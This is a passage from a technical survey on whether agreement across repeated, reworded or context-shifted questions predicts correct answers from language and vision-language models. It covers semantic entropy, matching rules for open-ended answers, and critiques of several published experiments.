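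These calculations don't contradict Khan and Fu's main finding that answers with more agreement were more often right, on unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones. They also don't apply to a user who has no confidence scores. If an interface returns only answers, accepting only those with five agreements is better than accepting everything, though on OK-VQA more than 40% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. But Khan and Fu assume that a black-box model provides raw confidence scores, and they use them to rank the answers at every level of agreement. A user with those scores would do better to rely on confidence alone than to demand full agreement.

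A milder rule, which drops only the questions with no agreement at all, might help a little. On OK-VQA, the questions without five agreements are spread roughly equally over the other five levels, so about 12% of the dataset should have no agreement, and dropping these questions leaves 88%. BLIP's coverage of the remaining questions at 20% risk is 30%, or about 26% of the whole dataset, compared with 25% for confidence alone. At 40% risk, it covers 65% of the whole dataset, compared with 61%. If agreement added nothing to confidence, dropping answers couldn't increase the number that BLIP can give at the same risk, so these gains would be evidence that agreement does add something. They are small, and would disappear if more than about 17% of the questions had no agreement. On AdVQA, even this rule reduces coverage at 40% risk, from 51% to about 48%.

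### Problems with the familiar questions

On VQAv2, the results for BLIP and ALBEF are identical in all 90 table entries, which cover six levels of agreement and 15 levels of risk. The models' results differ on the other two datasets, so one model's figures were probably printed twice by mistake.

The figures seem to belong to BLIP because they imply an accuracy of about 84%, which matches BLIP's accuracy elsewhere in the supplement. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced ALBEF, reports 75.8% accuracy on VQAv2 test questions.

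The models may also have seen the VQAv2 questions they were tested on, with the correct answers, during training. Khan and Fu took their familiar questions from the validation part of VQAv2, which researchers normally keep out of training. But *BLIP* (2022) describes training the question-answering model on both the training and validation parts, following ALBEF's procedure, and *BLIP-2* (2023) describes the same practice. Khan and Fu used the models' official versions, though the 440,000 training examples they mention match the size of the training part alone. If the official versions did train on the validation part, that would help explain why BLIP's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well on VQAv2. It would also make the high agreement on that dataset a poor guide to how the method works on new questions.

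### Answers from a fixed list

Khan and Fu present their method as a test for open-ended questions, but in their main experiments the models chose from a fixed list of common answers. BLIP and ALBEF scored every answer on the list and returned the most probable one. In the original papers, the VQAv2 list has 3,128 answers for BLIP and 3,192 for ALBEF. Khan and Fu used the standard list for each dataset, and acknowledge that this procedure turns the task into a very large multiple-choice problem.

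The fixed list of answers makes agreements easy to count, because two replies match if they are the same entry and differ otherwise. A model that writes freely might output "scissors" once and "a pair of scissors" the next time, and the test would need a way to recognize these as the same answer. The list also keeps the models closer to the classifiers in the original definition. Success in this setting therefore doesn't show that the method works on free-form answers.

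### Paraphrases of the original question

In *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024) tested whether better rewordings make agreement more useful. They had a vision-language model paraphrase the original question in four ways. This avoids the generator's main defect because the new questions are based on what the user asked. The model under test abstained if too many of its answers to the paraphrases differed from its first answer.

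They compared this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found the words of its own answer. Low perplexity means high confidence. They scored each method by effective reliability, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, here averaged over six benchmarks and multiplied by 100. A model that never abstains scores its accuracy minus its error rate, which makes a useful baseline:

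| Model | Accuracy | Never abstaining | Perplexity | Agreement over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 49.9% | −0.2 | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| Idefics2, 8 billion | 59.8% | 19.6 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| InternVL-1.5, 25.5 billion | 67.9% | 35.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 |

For LLaVA, the weakest model, agreement clearly helped and did better than perplexity. For the two stronger models, it did worse than perplexity and hardly better than answering every question. This is partly because abstaining helps less when a model is usually right, since each correct answer withheld loses a point. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because under the same scoring perplexity raised InternVL's score by almost 5 points, while agreement raised it by 0.6.

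The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. For InternVL, agreement scored higher than perplexity on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that call for outside knowledge (77.5 against 76.4), and on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to similar pictures (59.0 against 56.1). On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, agreement scored only 3.6, below both perplexity (18.7) and never abstaining (12.0). The model must often have repeated its wrong answers when the mathematical problems were rephrased, and changed some of its right ones.

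## Which questions count as nearby?

Anyone who tests a language model's consistency has to decide which questions to treat as neighbors, because questions have no measure of distance comparable to the pixel differences between two photographs. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" differ by two letters and have different answers, while two questions with hardly a word in common can mean the same thing.

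The table applies four choices to one question: "Which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center with King Kamehameha IV in 1859?" The hospital is in Hawaii and the answer is Queen Emma. Xu and colleagues put a longer version of this question to a language model, and the related question in the last row is also theirs.

| Neighbor | Example | What stays fixed | What varies | What a changed answer shows |
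|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "In 1859, Kamehameha IV and what queen started the Queen's Medical Center?" | The meaning, if the paraphraser preserves it | Words and sentence structure | The answer depends on the wording, or the meaning has changed |
| Word swap by a fixed rule | "Which queen established the Queen's Medical Center…" | Sentence structure and, usually, the possible readings | One word or a short phrase | The model is sensitive to a small change, or the question is ambiguous |
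| Neutral context | "Hospitals often honor their founders." Then the question | Every word of the question | The text in front of it | Irrelevant text can dislodge the answer |
| Related fact | "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" | The subject | The question and its correct answer | Nothing by itself, but a wrong answer shows a gap in related knowledge |

The first three kinds of neighbor should have the same correct answer as the original question, so a program can count agreements. The related question has a different correct answer, "yes", so an agreement rate can't include it. Some of the questions that Khan and Fu generated from an image and an answer reworded the original, while others asked about something else.

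### How much to change

In the earlier Bayesian example, a right answer stayed the same on a neighboring question with probability a = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability b = 0.5, and five agreements raised the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.97. If the neighbors instead differed from the original only by a comma, a might be 0.99 and b 0.98. Five agreements would then raise the probability only to 0.61, because almost any answer, right or wrong, would stay the same after such a change.

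Larger changes can expose more errors, but they may also change the correct answer. If one rewrite in five changes it, and a model that was right changes its answer to match, *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.72. With *b* still at 0.5, an answer with five agreements has a 0.90 probability of being right. The larger loss is in coverage, because only 19% of right answers would now get all five agreements, compared with 59% before.

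Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, varied how much they changed each question. They had language models rewrite multiple-choice questions in four ways: replacing words with synonyms, restructuring the sentence, reconstructing the question more freely, and expanding it with extra detail. For each question, they took the most common answer across ten rewrites. The table gives results for the model Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. AUROC measures how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones.

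| Rewrite | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | – |
| Synonyms | 61.9% | 0.846 |
| Restructured sentence | 55.5% | 0.817 |
| Free paraphrase | 52.5% | 0.827 |
| Expansion | 60.2% | 0.847 |

Yang and colleagues suspect that rewriting completely destroyed the meaning of some questions. One of their examples asks what part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and one of the options is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version asks which organ or region starts these changes "through enzyme secretion". Saliva contains enzymes, but only the stomach and small intestine options mention them, so the added detail points to a wrong answer.

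Lost meaning may not explain the whole drop, since awkward wording can also make a question harder for a small model. On another set of questions, Llama-2-13B's accuracy barely changed, from 41.8% before rewriting to between 41.0% and 42.8% afterward, though it had fewer right answers to lose. No single size of change was best. Synonyms separated right from wrong answers as well as expansion did for Mistral, but expansion usually did better for the Llama models on ARC-Challenge.

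It is hard to check automatically whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, warn that two sentences can share most of their words but reverse who did what to whom. For example, "Who succeeded Mary I of England?" and "Whom did Mary I of England succeed?" use nearly the same words but have different answers. If a test treated them as paraphrases, it would mark a model that answered both correctly as inconsistent.

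### When the question is ambiguous

Paraphrasing can also remove ambiguity from the original question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with more than one legitimate reading, such as "When did the team win the championship?" Many tests for ambiguity have a language model paraphrase the question several times and look for disagreement among the answers. But the model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and it usually settles on one reading. If it picks the same team each time, the answers agree and the question looks clear.

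They instead change the question using rules that don't depend on its meaning. One rule replaces a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English words and their senses. Others expand "who's" to "who is", replace "who" with "which person", or add a short phrase such as "Hey so" to the beginning. These changes leave it unclear which team the user meant, and the model may resolve that ambiguity differently for different wordings.

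They collect five answers to the original question and one to each altered version, then compute how widely all the answers are spread. The next table gives results for the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AQuA, a set of 720 questions about photographs. Here AUROC measures how well the spread separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, so it does not directly measure whether the answers were right.

| Neighbors | AUROC for ambiguity |
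|---|---|
| None, the same question repeated | 0.644 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 0.637 |
| Swaps of words chosen with the model's internal signals | 0.708 |
| Fixed rules, carried out by a language model | 0.715 |
| Fixed rules, carried out by a simple program | 0.755 |

Chen and colleagues highlight the fall in AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637 when paraphrases replace word swaps. The last two rows are a closer test of their explanation, because the rules are the same and only the system that applies them differs. Giving the rules to a language model lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.040 on this dataset and three others.

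They also argue that paraphrasing a question can erase ambiguity that repeating it would have revealed. The better evidence for this is that, on the ambiguous questions, answers to the paraphrases were less spread out than answers to the repeated original. The difference between 0.637 and 0.644 is too small to support the claim, since with 540 ambiguous and 180 clear questions each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

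The rules depend partly on meaning, because they take synonyms from a word's most common sense. For a word with two senses, such as "crane", they therefore also select a reading. This matters less when it is unclear what a phrase refers to, as with "the team". On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the rules did worse than plain repetition for two of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long Wikipedia passages they supplied with these questions led the models to use one reading regardless of the wording.

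A model's answer can change between paraphrases because the question is ambiguous, not because the model is ignorant. If a user asks only "Which queen founded the hospital?", a model may name Queen Emma under one wording and another queen under the next, and each answer may be right for some hospital. The argument for consistency depends on the question having a single correct answer, and this one doesn't. Asking the user which hospital they meant would be better than discarding the model's answer. A paraphraser that silently inserts "the Queen's Medical Center" makes the answer stable even if the user had another hospital in mind.

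But an unstable answer doesn't show that the question is ambiguous either. With the model Gemma-3-27B, the rules flagged 376 of AQuA's 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of its 180 clear ones. Of those 46, 22 asked the model to count something, which suggests that it couldn't see the picture well enough. Three quarters of the questions in AQuA are ambiguous. If only a tenth were, then at the same rates 23% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous, and most of the instability would come from the model.

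Small changes in wording don't expose every ambiguous question. Of the 164 ambiguous questions that the rules failed to flag, 154 didn't make clear which object or person they referred to. In many of these cases, the model seems to have picked the most prominent candidate and kept to it under every wording.

### Text in front of the question

Wu and colleagues leave the question unchanged and put a sentence in front of it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a record by the singer Rosalía. The added sentence must stay on topic, neither support nor contradict any answer, and do more than restate the question.

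GPT-4.1 writes these sentences, and a program rejects any that are too similar to one it has already accepted. Wu and colleagues measured the similarity of known paraphrases and set the cutoff so that only 5% of the pairs fell below it. They conclude that at most 5% of the accepted sentences are redundant. That doesn't follow, because the share also depends on how often GPT-4.1 repeats itself. If it produced mostly paraphrases, many of the accepted sentences could be redundant.

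To test whether the added sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues gave 26 models a set of high-school statistics questions, asking each question 30 times with added context and 30 times without. The difference in the number of right answers centered near zero, so the sentences are unlikely to have mostly helped or mostly hurt. Sentences that give away the answer could still offset ones that mislead, and Wu and colleagues accept that the check can't show each sentence is neutral. They also ran it on only one of their six benchmarks.

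Their score compares the answers to the original question with the answers given in context:

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′).

P is the distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution when context precedes it, and D is a distance between the two, scaled from 0 to 1. Unlike an agreement rate, this score can be perfect even when the model is guessing. A model that outputs "Emma" half the time and "Victoria" half the time, with or without context, has P = P′. Even so, the score predicted correctness better than agreement over paraphrases did in the experiments.

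An added sentence can also make an ambiguous question more specific. For example, a remark about London hospitals before "Which queen founded the hospital?" would indicate that the hospital is in London, even though the question itself hasn't changed.

Neutral context is hard to recognize in advance, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. One model named Queen Emma every time they asked who had founded the Queen's Medical Center with the king. When they preceded the question with a single exchange in which another participant confirmed that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model answered "Queen Victoria". The exchange was true and had nothing to do with the hospital, so a person might well judge it neutral. It was misleading only because of its effect on the model, and that effect is what a consistency test is supposed to measure.

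### Related facts

Xu and colleagues propose that a model holds a fact firmly if it also knows the facts around it. They call their measure Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

S = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m).

Here p₀ is the share of correct replies to the target question in 30 tries, and pᵢ is the share of correct replies to the i-th of m related questions in ten tries. The second factor is the geometric mean of the pᵢ values, which keeps scores comparable between facts with different numbers of related questions.

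Suppose a model always names Queen Emma and always answers seven of eight related questions correctly. If it gets the eighth right five times out of ten, the score is 0.5^(1/8), or 0.92. If it is right only once in ten, the score is 0.75. If it is never right, the formula as written gives a score of zero, regardless of what else the model knows about the subject.

The score comes from a choice between two hidden states, one in which the model has a coherent understanding of the subject and one in which it has memorized an isolated fact. In the first state it would answer nearly all the related questions correctly, while in the second it would have to guess. The probability of guessing eight yes-or-no questions correctly is 1 in 256, so a full set of right answers strongly favors coherence, provided that coherent understanding wasn't very improbable to begin with. Taking the geometric mean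 discards part of the evidence, because two perfect answers get the same score as eight.

The dataset has 2,000 facts, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences, and sport, and leaves out facts that change over time. Each has 7.84 related questions on average. A language model wrote them from the correct answer, in three forms:

- a yes-or-no question about an attribute, such as whether a city is in a particular county
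- a yes-or-no question about something that follows from the answer
- a multiple-choice question that separates the answer from similar ones.

A second model instance had to answer each question without seeing the original, a third system checked it against web searches, and at least two of three human experts had to approve it. The instructions also required each question to make sense on its own. "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" arguably doesn't, because it doesn't identify which Emma. The model answered "no", which Xu and colleagues read as a failure to connect Queen Emma with the hospital, but the model may not have known whom "Emma" referred to.

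In another case, a model was asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railroad began, and it answered "Belfast" in every sample. When asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. We can see that these answers contradict each other without knowing where the railroad began or where Belfast is.

### Holding out under pressure

Xu and colleagues wanted a new measure because of their pilot experiment, in which a misleading discussion cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Resampling agreement had been perfect for all 995 questions, so it couldn't have predicted which third of the answers would survive.

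In the main experiment, they again kept only questions that a model had answered correctly every time. They ranked these by Neighbor-Consistency Belief and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35% under two kinds of pressure, from other participants in a discussion and from texts attributed to sources such as blogs or academic papers. The table shows accuracy under pressure. Without pressure, accuracy was at least 99%.

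| Model | Questions per group | Participants: low scorers | Participants: high scorers | Sources: low scorers | Sources: high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 161 | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 215 | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Accuracy was 8 to 12 percentage points higher on high-scoring facts in every comparison. The gap persisted in versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and when the researchers used only a fifth of the related questions. These accuracies leave out replies in which the model declined to answer. Qwen3-30B Thinking declined more often on low-scoring facts, so its figures don't capture the whole difference between the two groups.

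Most high-scoring facts were also well known. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model gave them a median popularity of about 7, compared with about 4 for low-scoring facts, and rated them as easier. A model has probably read about a famous person's birthplace many times, which could explain both why it knows the related facts and why it resists a false claim. The comparison didn't hold popularity fixed, so we can't tell how much the related questions add beyond an estimate of how famous a fact is.

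Xu and colleagues then tried to teach a model new facts that would withstand pressure. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had initially gotten wrong. They trained one version of the model on paraphrased questions and answers, and another on questions with supporting evidence. For their own method, they made two copies of the first version, a teacher and a student. The student received each question after a passage of related or random text, and learned to give the same probabilities as the teacher, which received only the question.

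| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Average accuracy under pressure | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 92.4% | 30.9% | 61.5 |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% | 52.0 |
| Matching answers across contexts | 93.0% | 60.6% | 32.4 |

They describe the improvement as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%. In the table, the student's loss was 38% smaller than with supporting evidence and 47% smaller than with paraphrases. But the student had about twice as much training overall as the other versions. Its one pass through 30,000 examples matched their three passes through 10,000, but it started from a model that had already completed the paraphrase training.

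The model trained on paraphrases had seen many wordings of each fact and answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, yet it gave way to misleading context more than two-thirds of the time. Training on one kind of neighbor evidently did little to protect it against another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore context could also keep a false belief when given a valid correction.

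Users can't use Neighbor-Consistency Belief to check whether an answer is right, because computing it requires the correct answers to both the target question and the related questions. A user who already had the target answer wouldn't need the score. The experiments on existing knowledge also included only questions the model had answered correctly every time, so they measured how well correct answers hold up under pressure, not whether the score can detect wrong ones.

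A version for practical use would have to generate related questions from the model's own answer and look for contradictions, as in the Belfast example. It would miss errors that are consistent with the model's other answers. For example, a model that wrongly credits Queen Victoria with the hospital could still answer questions about Victoria's life correctly.

### Altered images

Related questions have different correct answers from the original, and altering an image can also change the correct answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, states as a general principle that probabilities should stay the same when rewording preserves the information, but change when the evidence is altered. In Dixon's experiments, probability estimates derived from two language models changed little under paraphrase and responded to altered evidence,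 but they also depended on the order in which the prompt presented the evidence.

Adding a little noise to a photograph is like paraphrasing a question about it, because the object is still plainly visible and the answer should stay the same. Enough noise hides the object completely. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reports that the model LLaVA-1.5's performance on POPE, a test of whether models name objects that aren't in the picture, fell clearly as noise increased. Past some noise level, a changed answer is a reasonable reaction to missing evidence rather than a sign of weakness.

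*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* removes the part of the image that bears on the question and compares the probabilities of the model's output before and after. If they hardly change, the model probably wasn't relying on the image. Stability is therefore a warning sign in this test, whereas stability across paraphrases suggests that an answer is reliable. The method did about as well as existing methods based on probabilities, and sometimes better, when tested with four models on a set of adversarial questions that require outside knowledge.

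Such a test might need to look at more than the final answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) finds that vision-language models generally keep giving a definite yes or no when the visual evidence is extremely weak or absent, and that offering "unknown" as a third option helps only partly. If a model keeps nearly all its answers after the evidence is removed, keeping any one of them is little evidence that it was right. Some answers should also stay the same, because a model that can no longer see the bananas in a picture can still reasonably say that they are yellow.

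## When are two open-ended answers the same?

An agreement rate depends on what counts as a match. Class labels, or answers picked from a fixed list as in Khan and Fu's main experiments, are either identical or different. Free text needs a rule for deciding which answers match.

### One question, five rules

Suppose someone asks a model when the Titanic sank, and it answers "1912". This invented example shows its replies to five rephrasings of the question. "Yes" means the rule counts the reply as a match.

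| Reply | Exact match | Contains "1912" | Two-way entailment | Embedding similarity | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The Titanic sank in 1912." | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "15 April 1912" | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "The early 1910s" | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "In 1911, not 1912" | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agreement rate | 20% | 80% | 40% | 100% | 60% |

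Exact match compares the text, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so it rejects a full sentence that means the same as a short answer. Checking for a shared piece of text solves that problem, but it also matches "1912" with a reply that explicitly rules out 1912. Two-way entailment requires each answer to imply the other, so it treats "1912" and a particular day in 1912 as different answers, because the year doesn't imply the day.

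The entries in the last two columns are assumptions, because they depend on the model and its settings. Embedding similarity turns each answer into a list of numbers and accepts a pair if the lists are similar enough. All five replies concern the date of the same event, so a low cutoff could accept them all, including the contradiction. A judging model is a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The one assumed here ignores extra detail but rejects vague answers, and different instructions could change that.

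The same five replies therefore give an agreement rate anywhere from 20% to 100%.

### Grouping answers by meaning

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. It checks this with DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model receives the question along with each answer, because "1912" by itself isn't a statement and can't entail anything.

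They use this rule to measure how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings:

1. Ask the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
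4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c).

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The result, called the semantic entropy, is zero if all answers have the same meaning and grows as the answers spread over more groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treating all three as different gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

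Many black-box models don't reveal these probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore also use a discrete version, in which p(c) is the share of sampled answers in group c. They report that it performs about as well. The Titanic example has six answers, counting the original. Exact match puts two of them together and leaves four alone, for an entropy of 1.56. Two-way entailment puts three together and leaves three alone, for an entropy of 1.24. If a judge grouped everything except the 1911 reply together, the entropy would be 0.45.

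Semantic entropy also differs from an agreement rate because it measures the model's uncertainty about the question rather than the support for a particular answer. If nine answers are "1912" and one is "1911", the entropy is 0.33 whichever answer the user received. The agreement rate is 8/9 if the user received "1912" and zero if the user received "1911".

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question from a model with 30 billion parameters. The answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tested sentence-length answers and found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as different.

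Grouping by meaning is less useful when answers are only a few words long. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that replacing exact match with entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026 on two sets of short-answer questions. The entailment model was small, so its mistakes may have outweighed the benefit of the few paraphrases it caught.

These experiments repeat an unchanged question, so they measure a form of resampling agreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by rephrasing the question, and the same grouping would work there. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses two-way entailment to find stable errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy can't flag these errors.

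### Answers of different precision

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which two-way entailment was too strict. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The year doesn't imply the day, so the method put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication.

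An agreement rate measures how often replies support the original answer, so we only need to check whether each reply entails that answer, not whether the answer entails the reply. "15 April 1912" supports "1912" because it entails it. "The early 1910s" doesn't, because it could also mean 1911. With this test, the agreement rate in the Titanic example would be 60%. If the original answer had been "the twentieth century", then "1912", "1913" and "1945" would all support it, which is reasonable because a model can be reliable about the century without being reliable about the year.

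Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, so its matching rule must work in both directions. It must also be transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Strict two-way entailment has this property, but looser rules may not. In an experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They loosened the rule because DeBERTa missed somewhat more matches than larger models did.

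Under this looser rule, how certain the model looks can depend on the order in which its answers arrive. For example, "1912" matches both "14 April 1912" and "15 April 1912", but the two dates contradict each other. If "1912" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is zero. If "14 April 1912" comes first, "15 April 1912" has to start a new group and the entropy is 0.64.

Even the strict rule can fail in this way, because an entailment model sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no problem in practice. *HEDGE* (2025) removes the dependence on order by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches. One mistaken match could then join two large groups with different meanings, although *HEDGE* also filters out contradictions.

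Dixon lists the possible meanings in advance and assigns phrases to them, which avoids comparing answers with each other. In one illustration, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean that a patient needs urgent attention. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of "urgent" remains 0.60. If we listed individual years as the possible answers to the Titanic question, "15 April 1912" would count as 1912 and "the early 1910s" would remain unassigned. The method suits tasks with a few known outcomes better than open-ended trivia, where nobody can list all the answers beforehand.

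### How often the rules make mistakes

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's decisions by hand on each of two sets of questions. The model was right on 92.7% of the decisions for trivia questions and about 95% for questions about a passage. When they sampled answers so randomly that many were nonsense, its accuracy fell to 61%. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a clustering accuracy of 94%. In most of the errors, replies that all amounted to "I don't know" were put in different clusters.

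*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that splitting equivalent answers makes a model look less consistent than it is, while merging different answers makes it look more consistent. Small error rates also add up when a test requires full agreement. If a rule misses 7% of true matches and its errors are independent, five replies that all mean the same as the original will pass only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵).

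Judging models do very well when the answer is a number. On exam questions with whole-number answers, a judge in *KCSAT-ML* (2026) agreed with a rule-based program in 99.3% of the cases where the program could extract an answer. On other material they make more mistakes, and not always in the same direction:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge rejected 15% of the legal answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were correct but not specific enough.
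- In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87% of the marking decisions, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Here the judge was slightly too lenient.
- In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers, but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

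These judges compared answers with a reference or a marking scheme, so their error rates may differ when they compare two answers from a model.

Researchers also need a matching rule to decide which answers are correct, and this choice can change how good a consistency test looks. Kuhn and colleagues normally counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference. When they required an exact match instead, the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83 on trivia but fell from 0.77 to 0.67 on questions about a passage, which have longer answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that averaging over several judges can't remove an error they share. If the judge that counts agreements also marks the answers, it may count an unusual but correct wording as both a disagreement and an error, and the test would then appear to have predicted a mistake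 that the model didn't make.

### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person can agree on every date without entailing each other if one mentions her family and the other her profession. Researchers therefore split a long answer into single claims and look for support for each one.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. For each prompt, each model wrote one answer to be checked and ten more. A language model split the first answer into claims, about 25 on average, which were then checked against Wikipedia.

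The simplest method checks whether each of the other answers, taken as a whole, entails the claim. For a claim s and m other answers yⱼ, the score is

(1/m) · Σⱼ P(yⱼ entails s),

where an entailment model supplies the probabilities. A second method collects the distinct claims from all the answers, links each claim to the answers that entail it, and gives a higher score to claims with a central position in this network. The last turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and compares the replies. Farquhar and colleagues had used a version of it for biographies.

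The table shows the AUROC for separating correct claims from incorrect ones, as a range over the five models. The last column shows how many extra texts language models have to generate for one answer with 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Network of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
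| Question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The simplest method was never more than 0.01 behind the best. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. Scoring whole sentences gave a lower AUROC than scoring claims, and a sentence can contain both a correct claim and an incorrect one.

An answer that leaves a fact out doesn't entail it, so true but minor facts can get low scores. If six of ten answers state a claim, three omit it and one contradicts it, the claim gets about 60%. Counting only contradictions against it would give 90%, but this method produced a lower AUROC in all ten combinations of model and dataset. How often a model mentions a fact is evidently some indication of whether it is true.

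Splitting the answers into claims was reliable. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that were unclear out of context. They also found that three claims were missing. Deciding which claims were correct was harder. Two judging models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims in a sample split evenly between those the first judge had marked right and those it had marked wrong.

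### Questions with several good answers

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain why turning claims into questions gave poor results. The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could give a different correct answer each time and appear unreliable. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer being tested. Asking for all her professions works better, because the complete list is the only correct answer.

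Suppose we ask for any one of the twelve countries in South America. A model that picks one of them at random is always right, but two of its replies match only 8% of the time. A model that always answers "Brazil" is also always right, and its replies always match. For such a question, the agreement rate reflects how varied the model's answers are, not their accuracy.

The same thing happens with real models. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when questions have several correct answers, the uncertainty scores of correct replies rise and overlap more with those of wrong ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about the number of levels in a game. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, are valid answers, but a predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8%.

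Sometimes we can treat two answers as the same if they agree on the part that matters. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) has a language model group answers by the diagnosis, drug or treatment they recommend and ignore differences in explanation. But the paper instructs the model both to group answers that recommend the same class of drug and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict when one answer recommends ibuprofen and another recommends naproxen, which belongs to the same class. The paper acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of detail.

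We have to make a similar choice for lists. If the question asks for all the members of a set, we can ignore order and compare the items. If it asks for a few examples, different lists can be equally good, so it makes more sense to check each item separately.

Good answers to a request for advice may recommend different things. A model asked how to spend a weekend in Rome can suggest museums one time and a day at the coast the next, and this difference is no reason to distrust either plan. But if one plan lists a museum as open on Mondays and the other lists it as closed, at least one is wrong, so an agreement rate for that claim is still useful.

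## How well does agreement predict correctness in language models?

Repeating a question doesn't require a paraphraser or risk changing the question's meaning, so rewording it or putting it in a new context is only worthwhile if doing so exposes more errors than repetition does.

### The first rephrasing methods

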